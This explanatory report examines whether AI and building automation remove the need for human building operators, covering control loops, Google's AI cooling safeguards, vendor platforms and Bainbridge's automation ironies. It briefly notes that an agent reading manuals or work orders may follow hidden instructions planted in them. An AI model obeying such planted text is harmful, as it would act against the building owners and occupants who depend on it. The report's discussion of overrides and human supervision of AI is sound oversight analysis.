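# Human operators in automated buildings: whether automation removes the need for skilled oversight, and which roles remain

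## What building operators do and what automation does

Large offices, hospitals, hotels and university buildings have central plant: boilers that heat water, chillers that cool it, and fans that push air through ducts to the rooms. A building operator, often called a building engineer or stationary engineer in the United States, runs this plant from day to day. A building automation system, or BAS, is the network of sensors, controllers and software that runs the same plant automatically. Bobker, Joseph and colleagues observed in *Operational Effectiveness in Use of BAS* (2013) that human operators and machines together run the largest and most complex buildings, and that people disagreed about whether this was a good thing. People still disagree, and software has since taken on more of the work.

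### One air-handling unit through a day

An air-handling unit is a large casing that holds fans, a filter, and coils of pipe for hot and chilled water. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Burnaby, Canada, as its running example. The unit serves six classrooms and an office area on the fourth floor of a teaching building. Air returning from the rooms mixes with outdoor air, and three dampers (movable flaps) control the proportions. The supply fan draws the mixture through the filter and over the coils. Ducts then carry the air to a terminal unit for each zone, where another damper controls how much the zone gets.

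A control loop keeps the air leaving the unit at the right temperature. Pertzborn and Veronica (2021), in *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide such a loop into four parts: the process (here, air passing over the cooling coil), a measurement of it, a controller, and an actuator that moves the chilled-water valve. The controller has a setpoint, which is the value it tries to hold, say 13 °C. A sensor in the duct reads 15 °C. The controller takes the difference, e = 2 °C, and computes a valve signal u:

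u = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of e × Δt over past readings)

The valve opens further, more chilled water flows through the coil, the air cools, and the next reading starts the calculation again. In NIST's laboratory this happens every 10 seconds. The constants K_p and K_i set how strongly the controller reacts. With the first term alone, the temperature can settle slightly off the setpoint. The second term grows while any error remains, so it keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. This method is called proportional-integral (PI) control, and it is satisfactory for most heating and ventilation loops, according to *Fundamentals of Control*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers.

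On a cool day, a unit like the one in Burnaby could follow an example timetable from Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues. The occupied hours are 7:00 to 22:00. The room heating setpoint is 21 °C during those hours and about 16 °C otherwise, while the supply air stays at about 13 °C.

At 4:00 the fan is off and the rooms are losing heat. If a room drops to 16 °C, the heating comes on to hold it there. Some time before 7:00, the BAS begins the morning warm-up. ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* describes the method, called optimum start. The software uses the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the capacity of the plant to calculate the latest start that still has the rooms warm by opening time. During warm-up, the BAS keeps the outdoor damper shut and raises the supply-air setpoint.

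At 7:00 the unit changes to occupied mode and begins to send out cool air, even though the day is cool. People, lamps and computers heat the inner rooms of a large building, and those rooms usually need cooling all year. The unit may not need chilled water for this. If x is the share of outdoor air in the mixture, then

mixed-air temperature = x × outdoor temperature + (1 − x) × return temperature

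When the outdoor air is 5 °C and the air returning from the rooms is 21 °C, mixing equal parts of each gives 13 °C, which is the setpoint. Engineers call this economiser operation.

On a warmer afternoon, with the classrooms full, outdoor air is no longer cold enough to cool the building. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization* describes how the cooling system responds. As a room warms up, its damper opens. This lowers the pressure in the supply duct, so the fan moves more air. The extra air leaves the cooling coil warmer than before, so the chilled-water valve opens. The chiller then has more heat to remove and raises its output, and at some load another chiller has to start. All of these adjustments happen without an operator. When the occupied hours end at 22:00, room temperatures drift back towards 16 °C.

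Suppose instead that the valve's motor seizes with the valve half shut. The supply air gets warmer and the controller raises its signal to the maximum, but the air stays warm. Once the temperature passes a programmed limit, the BAS shows an alarm. The BAS records the temperature and its own command, but it can record the valve's position only if the motor reports it. An operator can enter an override, a manual command that replaces the automatic one until someone or something releases it. Here the operator might set the fan to a fixed high speed, because a lot of air at 17 °C can provide some of the cooling that less air at 13 °C would. That may keep the classrooms bearable until someone frees the valve.

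The ASHRAE handbook warns against mounting thermostats near copiers and coffee makers because a control can measure conditions only at its own location. Some protective devices are also designed to stop the plant until a person intervenes. For example, the fan shuts off when duct pressure passes its high limit, and the handbook recommends a manual reset.

### The layers above the loop

A loop of this kind provides local control. It holds one value and has no information about how this affects the rest of the building. The BAS coordinates the loops. It follows the schedule, switches between modes, passes readings between controllers, stores them, and raises alarms. It does all this by carrying out a sequence of operations written by an engineer and a programmer. ASHRAE calls such sequences very difficult to write well, so a new building needs commissioning, which means testing and adjusting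 its systems to make them work as intended. The handbook recommends repeating this periodically in existing buildings.

Some of the rules that coordinate the loops are very simple. The baseline controller in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), which adapts ASHRAE's Guideline 36 on control sequences, revises the duct-pressure setpoint every two minutes. It lowers the setpoint by 12 pascals when no zone needs more air and raises it by 12 for each request, keeping it between 250 and 600 pascals. This requires no model of the building, but a single thermostat with a false reading can make its zone keep requesting air. The fan then runs faster than it should until someone corrects the zone or removes it from the logic. A BAS also has little control over some equipment. Pertzborn and Veronica note that it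 can typically switch a chiller on and off, while the manufacturer's own controller regulates the refrigeration inside.

Fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) is software that searches building data for equipment or control faults and suggests causes. Many of its tests use elementary physics. For example, an addendum to Guideline 36 (ASHRAE, 2021) includes a check that, in economiser operation, the air leaving the unit is no warmer than the mixed air going in. If it is warmer, hot water may be leaking through a closed heating valve, or one of the two sensors may be wrong. It is not always possible to tell which from the data, and then a person has to go and measure. FDD works from stored readings, which were taken every 15 or 30 minutes in the systems that Bobker and colleagues described and can be logged every minute in newer installations. Most products of 2013 gave the operator a list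 of alarms and recommendations but did not adjust the plant themselves.

A supervisory optimiser uses rules, a predictive model or machine learning to choose setpoints and schedules for the BAS to carry out. It is meant to handle trade-offs between machines. In an example from Pertzborn and Veronica, an air-handling unit may perform best with water at 1.7 °C, while the chiller may perform better making water at 12.8 °C. No local loop can balance these needs, but an optimiser with a model of both machines can look for the water temperature with the lowest total cost. It can also take weather forecasts and electricity prices into account. Other optimisers use reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices through trial and reward. Google has used machine learning to run cooling plant in its data centres.

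Learning software can also work at lower levels of the control system. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish software that tunes the constants of an existing loop, software that replaces the loop's controller, hybrids with a predictive model, and software that generates setpoints and schedules. The choice matters for oversight because the ordinary loops can keep holding the last setpoints if software that only supplies them fails, but something else has to be ready to take over if the software moves the valve itself.

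Rooms change temperature slowly, so an optimiser can spend minutes on each decision. Its task is difficult because the result of a setpoint change depends on many factors that the software doesn't directly control. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, list heat stored in the building's structure, sunshine, humidity, airflow and equipment capacity. Sensors also drift out of calibration, and many fail without warning.

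The newest layer of automation is the language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with access to manuals, sensor records and software tools. A BAS may record thousands of points under cryptic names that differ between manufacturers, and much of these agents' promise is in making such records readable. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies and recorded who makes the final decision in each. The model may give recommendations for a person to decide on, write code or a report for a person to review, or issue commands without prior approval. One of the reviewed systems set temperatures in a real office, using heat maps, sensor data and occupants' feedback.

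Only four of the 66 studies reached a pilot in a real building, and none reported sustained operation. The review's search ended in March 2026 and left out preprints and vendor demonstrations, so commercial practice may well be further along. The review also found that agents that diagnose faults in several steps take seconds to minutes, which is too slow for real-time monitoring. This delay matters little for a setpoint that changes a few times an hour. Agents are more firmly limited by their access to the plant, because they can act on it only through the points that the BAS makes available.

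### The operator's tasks

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Stationary Engineers and Boiler Operators* (updated August 2026) counts 31,200 US jobs in this occupation in 2025, 18 per cent of them in hospitals. The category excludes facility managers, maintenance technicians and controls technicians, who also do building operations work. Stationary engineers start up, regulate, repair and shut down equipment. They watch gauges and computerised controls, check safety devices and keep logs. They often work in shifts where plant runs around the clock, and a small building may have only one stationary engineer.

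*Job Task Analysis Building Operations Professional* (Woodley, 2015) gives a fuller list, which a panel of practitioners drew up and a survey then checked, to set the weights of a certification exam. Operating the building carries 50 per cent of the weight, optimising it 20, planning 15, supervising staff 8 and budgeting 7. The operating half consists of 23 tasks, none weighted above 3 per cent, including daily rounds, equipment checks, tenants' requests, emergencies, repairs, outside contractors and abnormal operation. Analysing and optimising system performance, the part closest to what a supervisory optimiser does, accounts for 9 per cent. Exam weights don't measure hours worked, and the list predates today's AI, but the weights suggest that choosing setpoints was never most of the job. Ruiz, Day and colleagues interviewed 72 operators in seven countries for *Communication Breakdown* and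 likewise describe a role that balances occupants' comfort against the performance of the plant.

The job has changed since Woodley's list. Sokolowsky and Danuser report in *Building a Resilient Workforce* that the 2025 skills standard for Building Operator Certification, a US training programme, adds knowledge of AI tools that detect, diagnose and predict faults.

The table below roughly divides up the main tasks. The AI column lists tasks that AI software can partly do, though most buildings use it for fewer of them.

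| Task | BAS | AI, in part | Hands on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the plant | Reads sensors, stores trends, raises alarms | Picks out unusual patterns | Finding leaks, noises and smells where there is no sensor |
| Adjusting it | Holds setpoints, follows schedules | Chooses setpoints and start times | Moving manual valves and switches |
| Diagnosing faults | Flags readings outside limits | Suggests likely causes | Checking sensors, opening equipment |
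| Repairing, or calling a contractor | Can start standby equipment | Finds manuals and past repairs | The repair itself |
| Answering occupants | Responds to room thermostats | Interprets complaints and requests | Visiting the room |
| Testing safety equipment | Can run some test steps and record results | Finds the procedure | Inspecting and testing the devices |
| Restarting after a power failure | Starts equipment in sequence | Finds the procedure | Resetting tripped devices, checking for damage |

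Each task in the table involves some manual work on site. A resident operator does not have to do that work, though, and few of these tasks arise every hour.

### Controlling, supervising and being on site

Arguments about operators often conflate three questions: whether a person must control the plant by choosing its settings, whether a person must supervise it by following what the automation does and being able to change or stop it, and whether a person must be on site. The answers can differ for the same building on the same night. At 4:00 the air-handling unit needs nobody to control it, though somebody in another city may be supervising it through the BAS while the building stands empty. A contractor who comes in the morning to change a fan belt is on site but neither controls nor supervises the plant. An operator who sits next to the plant with the alarms muted supervises very little,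 despite being on site.

Evidence on one of these questions therefore does little to answer the others. If an optimiser chooses temperatures better than people do, that is a reason to let it, but somebody still has to reset a tripped fan. Needing someone to reset fans is also not a reason to have people approve every setpoint by hand.

Opinions differ on the future of building operators. Some people think operators are no longer needed, because automation runs the plant well enough for remote monitoring and occasional visits to cover the rest. Others think operators matter more, because a highly automated building can go wrong in ways that only a skilled person will notice and fix. A third view is that the work moves to other people and places, such as remote operations centres, controls specialists and contractors.

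## The case for running buildings without operators on site

Automation has already removed lift (elevator) operators from large buildings. They rode in the car all day, worked the doors and brought the car level with each floor by hand. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that lift operator was the only one that disappeared largely because of automation.

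This section presents the view that buildings can run without operators on site. Equipment may still break, but technicians can come when something needs hands-on work. A moderate version of this view keeps a person monitoring the building remotely, while a stronger version removes that person too.

### What happened to the lift operator

Elevator operators made several judgements on every trip, and engineers automated these a few at a time. In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the historian Lee Gray describes designs that a team at the manufacturer Otis submitted for patents in 1925. By then, machinery could slow a car and level it with the landing. The first design automated the choice of where to stop and sent only one car to answer each call. The operator still pressed the floor buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car. They also had switches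 for unusual situations, such as skipping floors when the car was full or moving it with the doors open in a fire. A second design, from May of that year, needed no operator. A weight-sensitive floor registered whether anyone was in the car, and the control panel had only the floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch.

Owners of large buildings took decades to adopt lifts without operators. Push-button versions had served private houses and small apartment buildings since about 1900. In *The Evolution of Elevators*, the Otis engineer Nichols dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, but he is presumably counting only large buildings. Part of the delay came from passengers. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) recounts that people walked in, saw no operator and walked straight out. In 1945 a strike by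 New York's lift operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners then demanded a change. The industry responded by adding a soothing recorded voice, a red stop button and an emergency telephone, and by running advertisements that showed children and grandmothers riding alone.

The number of lift operators in the United States rose from 87,000 in 1940 to 97,000 in 1950, then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. The number fell faster in New York, from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president's estimate in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*.

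This history gives advocates of unattended buildings a good argument. Most large buildings employ operators today, but that is weak evidence that they have to. Tall office buildings all employed lift operators in 1940, even though Otis had designed a lift that could run without one 15 years earlier.

Automatic lifts still need people, although nobody has to ride in the car all day. Mechanics maintain the lifts, somebody answers the emergency telephone and frees trapped passengers, and firefighters can take control of many lifts with a key switch. An unattended building would work in much the same way, with people coming to the site when the plant needs attention.

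The comparison has limits, though. Running a lift depends on only a few conditions, and cheap sensors can measure nearly all of them. A lift can also stop when something goes wrong, and a safety brake, which Elisha Otis invented in 1852, holds the car if the rope fails. Heating plant has no equivalent safe state, because a hospital whose boilers stop in January is safe only while the building stays warm. Passengers also took over part of the lift operator's job by pressing the buttons themselves, but occupants can't repair a seized valve. The lift operator was also an exception in Bessen's count, since automation over those 60 years was extensive but almost always partial.

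### Google's cooling plant

A closer precedent comes from Google's data centres, where the cooling plant, like a large building's, has to balance many machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how control of the plant passed from humans to AI. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators then vetted and entered. The operators learned from it, for example, to spread the cooling load across more machines. But they reported that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the plant directly in several data centres.

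Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors across the plant. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that also satisfies the safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it and carries it out. The software can make up to 288 recommendations a day. Operators understandably tired of carrying them out by hand, and anyone doing so would be unlikely to examine the last as carefully as the first.

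At launch, the system used 12 per cent less electricity for the same cooling than the plant had historically. Nine months later the reduction was about 30 per cent, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. These figures exclude the servers' own consumption. Because the comparison is with the plant's past performance, other changes may have contributed. Still, Google describes these data centres as already highly optimised, so careless operation beforehand is unlikely to explain the gain. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed to see the AI learn to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

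Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two of them act before any setting changes:

- The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards the doubtful ones.
- The chosen action has to pass two checks, one against constraints that the operators defined and another against the local control system's own limits.

Two more work for as long as the AI is in control:

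- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches continuously for breaches of the safety constraints.

The other four deal with trouble:

- After a breach, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
- It makes the switch smoothly, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
- The site's ordinary rules stay ready as fallback control, the simpler automatic control that takes over when an optimiser is off.
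- An operator can override the AI at any time, and the operator's command takes precedence.

Only the last of these safeguards needs a person at the moment something goes wrong. This supports the case for unattended running because it shows how much protection engineers can build in beforehand. But the operators had supplied the constraints, and Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. Google also kept its operators. It found that people don't need to choose the settings, but it did not test whether the plant could run without their supervision.

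### Trials and deployments in ordinary buildings

Unlike data centres, offices and hospitals are full of people who move about and complain, and their equipment is often old and badly documented. There is also less evidence from such buildings. In their September 2026 review of language models for heating and cooling, Neubauer and colleagues note that even for the more established methods, predictive control and reinforcement learning, there are few demonstrations in real buildings compared with simulations. Of the 15 studies they reviewed that used language models for control, 12 were done entirely in simulation.

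The main exception is Office-in-the-Loop, the system mentioned earlier that set temperatures in a real office. Sawada and colleagues ran it in two periods spanning about seven and a half weeks, with people still in the loop. Energy use fell by 47.9 per cent in the condition that relied on the language model alone. That is a large saving, but the percentage depends on how wastefully the building ran before. A language-model system for a hospital's chillers beat an expert's policy by only 1.9 per cent, in a simulation calibrated to the real plant. Although the equipment and the kinds of test differed, the two results suggest that software has less room to improve a building that a skilled operator already runs. The office trial was also too short to cover a full year of weather, or to show what the system would do as its sensors drifted.

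Commercial deployments have moved faster than the research literature. R-Zero, whose software connects to an existing BAS, signed up 5.5 million square feet of buildings in about three months, as Climate Control News reported in *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026). In the administrative areas of hospitals, its system cut heating and cooling energy by about 30 per cent within 60 days, with 99 per cent temperature satisfaction. The monitored zones were empty enough to go into standby about two-thirds of the time, so much of the saving probably came from detecting empty rooms. That is useful, but it is a much smaller job than running a hospital's plant. At 685 Third Avenue, a New York office tower of roughly 650,000 square feet, the software identified $77,000 of possible savings in its first 30 days, or about 12 cents per square foot, though people still have to make the changes needed to achieve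 them.

In October 2026, Honeywell, one of the largest makers of building controls, launched Forge Cognition, a more ambitious platform that puts AI agents on top of existing control systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, describes a pilot at Voyager, the 750,000-square-foot headquarters of the chip maker Nvidia, where the two companies tracked about 900 pieces of equipment against five targets. The agents found zones where the heating apparently kept running in weather too warm to need it. Honeywell has identified potential energy savings of close to 10 per cent there but hasn't yet achieved them.

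The pilot's other main result concerns alarms. In Voyager's security and access-control system, 90 to 95 per cent of alarms were false, and eight or nine people on each shift spent time clearing them. Honeywell trained a language model to separate real alarms from noise and reports up to 90 per cent fewer unnecessary alerts, but that figure is for the building management system, not the security system. For a building with nobody on site, the number of real alarms the model dismissed matters more, and the published results don't include it. The data to count them should exist, because operators at Voyager can open every alarm the model has classified and mark whether they agree.

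### Scarce staff, tireless software and automatic checking

Besides savings, a shortage of skilled staff gives owners a reason to want unattended buildings. Juan Picon, who heads Honeywell's building automation business, says in Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026) that owners manage increasingly complex buildings, often with fewer skilled people. Noda designed a rival product partly to ease a shortage of building engineers, according to Russo's *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (2026). Vendors have an interest in saying this, but Neubauer and colleagues also observe that most facility teams lack the expertise to resolve faults and optimise plant.

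If proponents of running buildings without on-site operators are right, comparing the software with an excellent resident engineer is unfair, because many buildings have no such engineer and can't hire one. Their realistic alternative is schedules that somebody programmed years ago and nobody has looked at since. Software that finds half the faults would be an improvement there, even if a good engineer would have found most of them.

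Software is also more consistent than a person. It applies the same tests at 4:00 on a Sunday as at noon on a Monday, and it doesn't leave an override in place because a shift has ended. It is also fast. In one recent deployment, R-Zero analysed the whole building within an hour of installation. The case for consistency is strongest for ordinary programs and numerical optimisers. Language models are less consistent, and one study in the 2026 review found that the same system gave different recommendations from one run to the next.

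The objection that automation can run plant but can't work out what is wrong with it has become weaker. Neubauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which additional training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, from 29.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on a standard test of faults in air-handling units. Its accuracy stayed above 98 per cent on data from units not included in its training. In another experiment, researchers introduced an error into a sensor in a real laboratory system. An AI agent corrected for it using a digital twin (a software model of the plant), and the twin's average error fell from 1.04 °C to 0.30 °C. Such tools could save some visits to check sensors as well as some desk work.

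The GPT-3.5 model needed separate training for each additional type of equipment, and it sometimes named the right fault but gave the wrong cause. A technician who trusted the explanation could replace a working part.

AI can also check other software's decisions before they reach the building's equipment. *AI-driven building models* (Climate Control News, 2026) describes a NanoTech product that gives customers a physics-based model of their own building, where AI agents can test operating changes before anyone makes them. Google's system already used two separate layers of checks. Supporters of unattended buildings can therefore argue that a second program would do the supervisor's job better than a tired person on a night shift. Such a check works well when the second program has independent information, but if both programs read the same faulty thermometer, they may well make the same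 mistake.

### What the vendors claim

Vendors that advertise autonomy promise less than the word suggests. Siemens' *Human-centric autonomous buildings* describes buildings where AI agents act "with minimal intervention" and systems detect and fix their own problems, but it also states that "autonomy does not eliminate the human role". In Siemens' account, operators validate the AI's findings, tailor solutions and plan for the long term. Siemens does expect fewer operators, since it says autonomous buildings let "a reduced staff" concentrate on important decisions.

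Honeywell is more cautious in practice than in its publicity. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told Lichtenberg that the company had not opened up Forge Cognition's autonomous mode, although Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) presents the manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as available to customers. Venkatarayalu expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers will decide when to switch. He also said, "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place." R-Zero's chief executive, Jennifer Nuckles, predicts buildings that act "within the guardrails operators establish".

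None of these companies takes the strong position that a building needs no supervision. That isn't very good evidence against the position, because they have commercial reasons to avoid it. They sell to facility managers, who are unlikely to buy a product advertised as their replacement, and a company that declared supervision unnecessary would be blamed the first time a building froze. Their products fit a moderate position much better, which is that operators are still needed but not on site. If the software handles routine decisions and sends a person only the exceptions, that person can look after several buildings remotely.

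### The barriers, and whether they will last

The most systematic reason for doubt is the 2026 review, in which Neubauer and colleagues graded the 66 studies by how close each system was to practical use. They rated none as ready now, three as near-term and 63 as suitable only for research. These grades weaken the case less than they seem to, because a system counted as ready only if it had sustained or repeated use under human oversight and no independent authority over safety-critical actions. No unsupervised system could have qualified, however well it worked. The review also covers only language models, whereas Google's cooling system used neural networks that predict energy use from sensor data.

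The barriers behind the grades are more informative:

- **Errors that still run.** A language model can write a building model or a piece of code that works without complaint but has the wrong schedules or the wrong connections between machines.
- **Missing protection.** The prototypes largely lack a layer that blocks unsafe commands, an independent watch on the sensors and a fixed fallback controller.
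- **Changing models.** Providers update their models without notice, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn.
- **Data rules.** Privacy law restricts what a building may send to an outside AI company about its occupants.
- **Hostile text.** An agent that reads manuals and work orders may follow instructions that somebody has hidden in them.

Several of these objections have good answers. The review describes its grades as reflecting "current evidence, not permanent limits". The models the studies used most, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes and can take in far more text at once. One pilot system was unfit for practical use partly because its model could read only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, a limit that has since disappeared. Engineers can build the missing protection, and Google had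 most of it in 2018. An owner can also run an open model on the site's own computers, which keeps occupants' data in the building and prevents unannounced updates, although none of the reviewed studies tested this under real data rules.

Better models won't remove every barrier. Hidden instructions will remain a danger for any agent that reads outside text and controls equipment, and connecting an old building can still cost more than the software saves. Above all, Neubauer and colleagues say that autonomy requires rigorous field testing, however capable the model. Such tests have to last through at least a full year of weather and include real equipment failures. They also need people who can recognize the software's bad decisions, so a building meant to run without operators will have to start with some. Honeywell's two to three years of supervised operation could serve as such a test if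 the company publishes how often its operators had to intervene and what would have happened otherwise.

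## The case that automated buildings need more skilled operators

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known case against expecting automation to reduce the need for skill. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but people who defend the building operator's job today use much of the same reasoning. They add that operators know things about a building that its sensors miss.

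### Bainbridge's argument

In Bainbridge's argument, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks aren't chosen to suit people, and often nobody has thought about what help the operator will need. In a building, they might include resetting a tripped fan, tracing a smell, and working out why a room is cold when every reading looks normal. Automation takes over the easy parts of the job first, which Bainbridge thought could make the hard parts harder.

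Operators also have to take over when the automation can no longer control the plant. By then something has probably gone wrong already, and someone who hasn't been following the process must take unusual actions. Operators of manually run plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to answer an alarm quickly can't do that.

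Automation can also hide a growing fault. Suppose a closed heating valve in an air-handling unit starts to leak hot water. The controller opens the chilled-water valve further to compensate, so the air still leaves the unit at 13 °C. The temperature alarm does not sound until the chilled-water valve is fully open and can no longer offset the leak, which may be months old by then.

Operators learn to deal with such problems through practice, and automation takes that practice away. In studies cited by Bainbridge, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target in both directions. An expert who has spent years watching automation may perform like a beginner, a loss usually called deskilling. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and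 seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The operator's remaining task is supervision. Bainbridge points out that attention to a display where little happens fades within about half an hour. Even an alert operator can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster than people do and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, even though the owner may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The winter settings that surprised an operator of Google's cooling plant were good, but a faulty sensor could have led to equally surprising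 ones, and the operator could not have told the difference from the settings alone.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators learn through ordinary work when alarms are frequent, but they learn very little from a plant that runs for a year without trouble. She suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of the process. The training should cover general strategies for solving problems, because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures can't cover those faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

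Practice also matters for morale. In her account, monitoring without the skill to take over is one of the worst types of job, because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

The argument calls for more skill, but it doesn't require more operators or having them on site.

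### Accidents since 1983

Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) compares the argument with later accidents and finds a close match. Strauch worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board and had helped investigate several of the accidents.

The case most like a remotely supervised building is an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost immediately. The operators decided the oil column had separated, which can happen where a pipeline rises and falls, and they twice ran the pumps to close the gap. That pushed more oil out through the rupture. They called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. They corrected it only after more than 17 hours and a message from someone at the site. By then over 800,000 gallons had escaped, and the clean-up cost more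 than $1 billion. The alarms had worked and the operators had trained on simulators, but the training had become routine and did not prepare them for this.

On a cruise ship, two senior officers gave the automatic navigation system settings that were unsuitable for the sea conditions. They raised its steering limit to silence the alarms, then left the bridge to the second mate, who knew nothing about the settings. When the ship began to turn too sharply, he took manual control, as operators generally learn to do, and made the swings worse. The ship tilted 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. A building's night operator who finds someone else's unexplained override is in a similar position, but has more time to think.

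Strauch also describes problems that Bainbridge did not foresee. Automation can hide the fact that a person never had the skill. The captain of an airliner that crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations, passing each on the second attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. On his last approach, the autopilot held the flight path correctly, but he failed to watch the airspeed, which he had to control himself. Designers also add functions faster than companies teach them. The US Federal Aviation Administration found in 2013 that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. Some companies also do the opposite of what Bainbridge advised. One airline that had a fatal crash in 2013 discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally.

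Strauch picked accidents that illustrate the argument, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. He concedes that the overall record has improved a great deal. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote his review, the country's last fatal jet airliner accident had been in 2013. He credits better training, which fits Bainbridge's argument, but also more reliable equipment, better procedures and closer oversight. Nothing in the record suggests that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

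### What operators know that sensors miss

For buildings, the argument relies more on local knowledge than on lost skills. *Automation Didn't Eliminate the Operator*, a May 2026 essay on the trade site AutomatedBuildings, gives the example of a BAS that recommends bringing in less outdoor air during extreme weather to save energy. The operator, however, may know that the building is hosting a large event or that a tenant is running a sensitive process. The software may also have no record of why somebody overrode a zone or of a damper that a contractor left in the wrong position. It may treat an alarm as minor even though it has come back six times after the same repair. The essay concludes that operators become more important as automation increases, because they can tell when the system's picture of the building is wrong.

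These examples are plausible, but the essay has no data on how often they occur or how often operators catch them. Studies of operators at work provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

Aune, Berker and Bye (2008), in *The missing link which was already there*, followed the daily work of operators in four Norwegian non-residential buildings of different sizes. They describe operators as mediators between a building's users and its technology, and argue that operators can improve energy efficiency with or without advanced systems, and with or without much involvement from users. Four selected cases can show that this is possible, but not how common it is. The finding also casts some doubt on the claim that automation makes operators more important, because if good operators make a difference in simple buildings too, they may have been just as important before automation.

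*The Information Gap in Occupant-Centric Building Operations* (Hahn, Heiler and colleagues, 2022) provides better support, from interviews with ten operators in southern Germany. When asked which sources of information helped them most, the operators named feedback from occupants twice as often as data from the building's systems. Occupants reported strange noises and abnormal temperatures that led operators to faults the BAS had not detected. The operators used BAS data mainly to check equipment and deal with malfunctions, and hardly ever reviewed stored readings. Those who spent more than half their working time in the building gave more weight to comfort than those who were there less, though with so few people this could be chance.

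Operators may know less about their occupants than the essay suggests. For *How Occupants Affect Building Operators' Decision-Making* (2020), a study led from Canada, Afroz, Hobson and colleagues interviewed 17 operators and managers from five organisations. The interviewees decide when air-handling units run, what the default room temperatures are and how much outdoor air comes in, largely on assumptions about who is in the building and what those occupants want. Each was responsible for between five and 160 buildings, and nobody can know the tenants of 160 buildings well. Ruiz and colleagues likewise found operators and occupants disconnected in their seven-country study. The German, Canadian and seven-country interviews all came from one international research project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

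A separate Danish study, *Investigation of work-practices, skills and everyday challenges of building operators* (2021), found gaps in technical knowledge. Kolarik, Lohmann Rasmussen and Steen Harbo interviewed 30 professionals in 23 organisations that ran office buildings. Complaints drove most of the work on indoor climate, and several respondents took an absence of complaints to mean that all was well. Twenty-three respondents had trained in using the building's control system, but only 16 had any training in indoor climate. When asked for the permitted range of room temperatures, respondents in five organisations gave a single temperature, apparently confusing the requirement with the setpoint. Respondents also left the system's data analysis tools largely unused because they saw no need for analysis.

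Bainbridge pointed out that people who can't follow a computer's calculations have to judge whether its results are acceptable. In a building, that requires knowing what the building is supposed to achieve. The Danish operators, however, had learned more about how to work the system than about what to aim for. Managers often took part in the interviews because their staff were too busy, so the interviews may not show exactly what the people closest to the plant know.

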